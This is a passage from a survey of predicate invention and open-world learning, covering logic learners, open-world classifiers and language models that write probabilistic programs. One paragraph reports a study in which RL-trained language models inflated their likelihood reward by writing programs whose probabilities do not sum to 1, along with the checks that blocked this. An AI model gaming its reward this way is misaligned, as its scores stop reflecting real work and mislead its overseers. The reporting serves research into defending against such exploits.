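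Inventing "parent" makes the search easier and can determine whether it succeeds. In Cropper and Morel's experiments, the program could use at most three rules, which would exclude the four-rule version of "grandparent". However, "parent" is an abbreviation. Any statement that uses it can be rewritten with "mother" and "father", so the invention does not give the program access to facts about anything else. Recursive definitions can express more than abbreviations can, but they too are built from the symbols supplied.

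Knowing when to invent a predicate is also hard. *SkillWrapper* (2025) gives robot planners a test for this. If a new outcome contradicts the planner's model, the program first checks whether it can repair the model with its existing predicates. Suppose a robot can lift one cup but not another, and its predicates describe both cups identically. No rule built from those predicates can distinguish the cups, so the robot needs a new one, perhaps "slippery".

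Language models can now propose such predicates. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ADVENT*, tested seven models on nine types of poker hand, disguised as trains whose cars had shapes and numbered loads. A language model looked at examples and proposed predicates, Prolog ran them on more examples, and the model revised them in light of the results. A standard logic learner then searched for a rule. A trial counted as a success only if the program found the correct rule:

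| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Logic learner alone | 0% |
| With predicates from a language model | 58% |
| With the language model's own criticism added | 73% |
| With Prolog checks instead | 80% |
| With Prolog checks, but no reuse of earlier predicates | 67% |

The zero in the first row applies when the cards have no fixed positions. With fixed positions, the logic learner found six of the nine rules without help.

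The disguise worked in that the language model mistook the data for a well-known puzzle about trains. But patterns such as "all the same shape" are familiar from many other settings, so we can learn little from the test about concepts that nobody has used before. People also supplied three basic predicates and labelled examples of each type of hand, so the program's task was to define categories that already existed. The robot system in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) likewise starts with object types, demonstrations and descriptions of the robot's controllers.

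### Adding classes to a classifier

*Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) describes a cycle for classifiers that keep learning after deployment. The classifier marks unfamiliar inputs as unknown, people sort and label them, and the classifier adds the new classes without retraining from scratch. Bendale and Boult's version represents each class by the average of its feature vectors, so adding a class means calculating its average. The classifier marks an image as unknown if it is too far from every class average.

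Bendale and Boult first trained the distance measure on 200 ImageNet classes and then added 300 more in three steps. In the final test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, their method did almost 74% better than the same kind of classifier without rejection. Most of that gain probably comes from rejecting unknown images, since the two performed about equally well when every class was known. They assumed that people labelled all the new images perfectly, but write that ideally the labelling would be automatic too.

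Generalized category discovery, a task Sagar Vaze and colleagues defined in 2022, uses clustering in place of a human labeller. The program receives labelled photographs of some classes and unlabelled photographs that may show those classes or new ones. It learns features that place similar images close together, then clusters all the images while keeping labelled images of the same class together.

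A program could divide the same photographs of birds by species, sex or background. It learns from the labelled classes which division people want. If those classes are species, it can find a new species, but it would be much less likely to discover that some of the birds are ill. Researchers also score the clusters against classes that people have already defined, so a useful grouping that nobody had thought of would count as an error.

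### Language models that write the model

A language model can add variables that the programmer of a probabilistic model did not foresee. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new probabilistic program for each situation. Given an English description of a sports event, a language model translates the observations and questions into code, adds background knowledge, works out which variables depend on which, and writes the full model in a probabilistic programming language. A standard sampling algorithm then calculates the answers.

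Wong and colleagues compared these answers with human judgments about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first two experiments, with 78 and 80 participants, the description named the variables. In the third, other people had added details, such as one athlete's energy drink and another's pulled shoulder muscle. The system wrote new variables for these details, multiplying pulling strength by 1.3 for the drink and by 0.7 for the injury. Twenty participants judged the same situations, and the system matched their judgments substantially better than the language model did when it answered without writing a program.

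The system extended its vocabulary here, which a fixed BLOG program cannot do, but people had already noticed and described the new causes. The researchers also included four example models in each prompt. According to their paper, the system "struggled to invent new primitives". It could not interpret remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the examples included a way to represent the order of events. The language model was Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expect newer reasoning models to write better programs. The experiments also measured agreement with people's judgments, which may be wrong, for example about energy drinks.

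In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) use language models to search for hypotheses more efficiently. Each hypothesis is a short English description and a Python program. As examples arrive one at a time, a language model proposes and revises hypotheses, and the system weights them by their simplicity and their fit to the data. The researchers tested how well the system predicted people's success at learning 250 algorithms from examples. With five proposals, it fitted the human results far better than an older system that searched up to 500,000 programs in a specially designed language.

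This is a large saving, though the target was again human performance. The weights also compare only the hypotheses the language model has proposed. If each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being correct, five proposals will include the correct hypothesis about 5% of the time, and 100 will include it about 63% of the time. If the model never proposes the correct hypothesis, the system can only choose the best of the wrong ones, as the engineer did with three faults.

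Automatic search also needs a score that a program cannot inflate. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning to write probabilistic programs, with the likelihood of the data as the reward. Within the first few training steps, the models began writing programs whose probabilities did not add up to 1. If such a program gives the possible values of each observation a total probability of 2, its likelihood for 100 observations is inflated by a factor of about 10³⁰. Correctly adding a new kind of thing to a program would rarely improve the score that much. The researchers designed a restricted version of Stan, a widely used modelling language, and its checks rejected every type of exploit they had found.

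*RefineStat* (2025) addresses more ordinary mistakes by restricting a small language model to valid distributions and parameters, and by replacing parts of the program that fail standard statistical checks. Neither kind of check can establish that a new variable corresponds to anything real. King regards predicate invention by language models as a research programme and not yet a finished result, because a proposed concept must also make correct predictions and survive experiments. The planet Vulcan was a valid hypothesis within Newton's theory and accounted for Mercury's orbit, but astronomers needed telescopes to show that it was not there.
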